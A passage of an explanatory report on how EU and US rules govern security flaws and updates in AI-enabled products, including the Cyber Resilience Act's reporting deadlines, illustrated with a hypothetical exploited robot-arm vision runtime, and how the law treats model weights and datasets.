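2. A protocol for making them, which covers how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make these changes without a new application. A change outside the plan still needs the usual review.

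### A rule about where software comes from

The United States does not apply the UN vehicle regulations. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published a rule that bans new passenger vehicles whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or direction. The rule restricts software by supplier and sets no standard for its quality.

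The rule took effect in March 2025. On its published schedule, the software ban already applies to new cars from model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows in model year 2030. Carmakers and importers must submit declarations that they comply. The Commerce Department had proposed that they also submit SBOMs, but dropped this from the final rule.

The software ban doesn't cover open-source code unless a company has changed it for its own product without sharing the changes. It also doesn't cover code from before March 17, 2026, provided that no banned company has worked on it since. "Automated driving" means a system that can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. The driver stays responsible when the camera's pedestrian detector is in use, so the detector isn't covered. The rule does cover the software that connects the car to the mobile network.

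### An exploited flaw in a factory robot

Suppose a company sells a robot arm in early 2028, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The arm uses a vision model to pick parts from a bin, and the factory can load new models over its network. An attacker uses a malformed model file to exploit an unknown flaw in the runtime.

| Time | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 6, 9:00 | A factory reports that a robot's vision computer restarted and then contacted an unknown address | Investigate |
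| Tuesday, March 7, 15:00 | Engineers find the malformed file and are reasonably sure that an attacker used it | The maker is now "aware" |
| Wednesday, March 8, 15:00 | Engineers are still studying the flaw | Early warning due |
| Thursday, March 9, 12:00 | The maker tells customers to block model loading over the network | Inform users |
| Friday, March 10, 15:00 | Engineers start work on a patch | Fuller notification due |
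| Tuesday, March 14 | The patch is ready for testing | Share it with the runtime's maintainers |
| March 15 to 23 | The maker repeats its safety tests | Final report due on March 23 |
| Friday, March 24 | The maker releases the signed update | Deliver it free of charge, with advice to users |
| March 25 to April 17 | Factories install it during planned stops, the last ones over Easter | Keep the update available |

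The first deadline depends on when the maker became aware. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the European Commission considers a maker aware once it has made an initial assessment and reached a reasonable degree of certainty. When the platform opened in September, it did not record when a maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The robot maker therefore needs its own log, or it may be unable to prove that the deadline runs from Tuesday and not from the factory's call on Monday.

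The final report is due before the patch is out. The 14 days run from the first "corrective or mitigating measure", which, read literally, includes the workaround of March 9. The maker would have to describe the workaround by March 23 and send details of the patch later.

The act would set no 24-hour deadline for reporting the same flaw in the camera. UN Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, to the approval authority at least once a year, or more often if relevant.

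### Fixing quickly and testing again

The robot maker must fix the flaw "without delay", but it must also confirm that the patched robot is safe to stand beside. In the example, the safety tests take more than half the time between the patch and its release. Skipping them could injure someone, since a new runtime may round numbers differently and place the gripper a few millimeters off. But each extra day of testing leaves robots dependent on a workaround that some factories will ignore.

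The Cyber Resilience Act reduces this conflict in two ways. The maker must deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. An engineer who wants to add an improved vision model to the March 24 update should wait, because the new model would need far more testing than the patch. The act also does not normally treat a security update as a "substantial modification", a change that would require a new conformity assessment. This applies even if the update changes how the product performs, as long as its only purpose is to reduce the security risk and the product's intended use stays the same.

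The Commission published guidance on such questions on July 27, 2026. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* mentions 67 practical examples but describes the guidance as non-binding. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission warns in the final version that a security update can be a substantial modification even though its purpose is security. Another law firm, Linklaters, says the March draft let manufacturers reuse tests for the unchanged parts of a product if they considered how the change affected the whole.

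The robot maker can use this approach to shorten its tests. A patch that only adds missing bounds checks should not change the result for a valid model. The maker can run the old and new runtimes on the same recorded images, on the robot's own processor, and compare the outputs bit by bit. If all outputs match, the earlier accuracy tests are still good evidence. The maker then has to test only how long each computation takes and whether the robot stops safely when the runtime rejects a file, because the patch could have changed both. If any outputs differ, it should repeat the full tests.

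This argument satisfies the cybersecurity law, but the robot must also comply with EU machinery law, where the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or increases an existing one. A patch can pass one test and fail the other, so the maker should record the results of both.

Regulators of cars and medical devices use similar compromises. Under UN Regulation 156, a carmaker can release a patch without a new approval if it has shown and recorded that the approved functions stay the same. The FDA generally does not require a new application for a change made solely to strengthen security, but the company must still validate the change. A predetermined change control plan is less useful in an emergency because the company must describe the change before it knows about the flaw.

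Installation adds a further delay that testing cannot shorten. The act requires automatic updates only "where applicable", and users must be able to postpone them. This is sensible for a robot, which should not restart in the middle of a shift, but it means some factories will run the old version for weeks.

### Software is listed, but data mostly is not

The law asks much more about software components than about the datasets and weights that determine what an AI model does.

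| Rules | Software components | Datasets and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | SBOM, checks on outside components, fixes during the support period | Protection of stored data against tampering; no express duty to list models or datasets |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Cybersecurity suited to the risk | Data quality rules; measures against poisoned data and poisoned pretrained models |
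| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Control of supplier risks; a record of versions and integrity data | Nothing specific to AI; weights matter as part of the installed software |
| ISO/PAS 8800, voluntary | Confidence in AI development tools | Specification, verification and maintenance of datasets; safety evidence for the model |
| Section 524B | SBOM, plan for patches | Nothing specific; a change control plan covers data and retraining if the company wants one |
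| US connected-vehicle rule | Who owns or controls the supplier | Nothing specific |

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code and an SBOM as a list of components in the software, so a file of weights does not clearly belong in an SBOM. A robot maker could therefore produce a perfect SBOM and have no record of where its training images came from. The act defines vulnerabilities more broadly, to include any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which would seem to cover a backdoor in the weights. If the maker had reliable evidence that an attacker had used such a backdoor, it would probably have to report the vulnerability within 24 hours, even though no law had required it to list the model.

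The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the attacks on data and models, because it requires makers of high-risk systems to take suitable measures against poisoning. Under the 2024 text of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product that meets that act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that the AI Act requires. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, records a further amendment to align the two laws, in force since August 2, 2026. The AI Act's data rules do not apply directly to cars, so the voluntary ISO/PAS 8800 is the most detailed source for the camera.

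### Objections from manufacturers

Manufacturers complain most about overlapping rules. ERT (2026), a group of large European companies, calls some obligations across the EU's data, AI and cybersecurity laws inconsistent and disproportionate. For example, if the attack on the robot also exposed factory workers' personal data, the companies might have to report it under data protection law as well. The Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, welcomes the idea in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) but argues that simplification must go further than a shared portal. The objection is fair, since a shared portal does not help much if each law still has its own deadlines and definition of an incident. The Council of the EU (2026)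 was still negotiating the package in June.

Manufacturers also feared that routine patches would count as substantial modifications. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, raised this concern in April 2026 and says that the final guidance reduces the risk. Roith (2026), in *CRA*, however, cites two statements by VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, as evidence that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still in dispute. The Commission can offer more guidance, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until then, a robot maker has to decide for itself whether each update is a substantial modification and keep its reasons on file.

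Technical standards are late too. A company that follows an officially recognized standard can presume that it complies with the parts of the act that the standard covers. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first supporting standard appeared only on November 18, 2026, with more than 30 others still in preparation. That standard sets out general principles, and detailed standards for particular products will follow. Companies can rely on a published standard for this presumption only after the EU lists it in its Official Journal. With about a year left before the main duties apply, the complaint about late standards is strong, particularly for companies whose products take several years to develop.

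The 24-hour deadline also worried security researchers. In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of specialists warned that governments would build up a collection of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or criminals could steal. In response, lawmakers let a CSIRT delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional cases, and the European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025. A delay limits how far a report spreads, but the first CSIRT still receives it before a patch exists, so the concern remains. The early warning can be brief. It has to name the countries where the product is on sale, if the maker knows them, but need not explain how to exploit the flaw. Reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability.

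### Objections from open-source maintainers

In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that the Commission's first draft could make it liable for any product containing its code, although it earned nothing from those products. Lawmakers changed the text considerably, and the final act does not apply to people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for. Publishing a free component for others to use does not count as commercial supply unless its maker earns money from it. Hosting packages, as PyPI does, does not by itself bring an organisation under the act.

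Foundations and companies that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use can be "stewards", which have lighter duties than manufacturers. An organization that supports a runtime such as ExecuTorch might be a steward. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help to develop, but they are exempt from fines. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* states that manufacturers must report from September 2026 and stewards "once applicable", because the article on stewards applies only from December 2027.

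Manufacturers that need evidence about the components they use may still demand it from unpaid maintainers. The act makes the manufacturer responsible for checking a component, and lets the Commission set up voluntary programs in which anyone, including a manufacturer, can pay for a security assessment of an open-source project. A manufacturer that finds a flaw must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. The robot maker therefore has to send its March 14 patch to the runtime's maintainers. If they reject it, which they are free to do, the maker would then have to maintain its own patched copy until the robot's support period ends.
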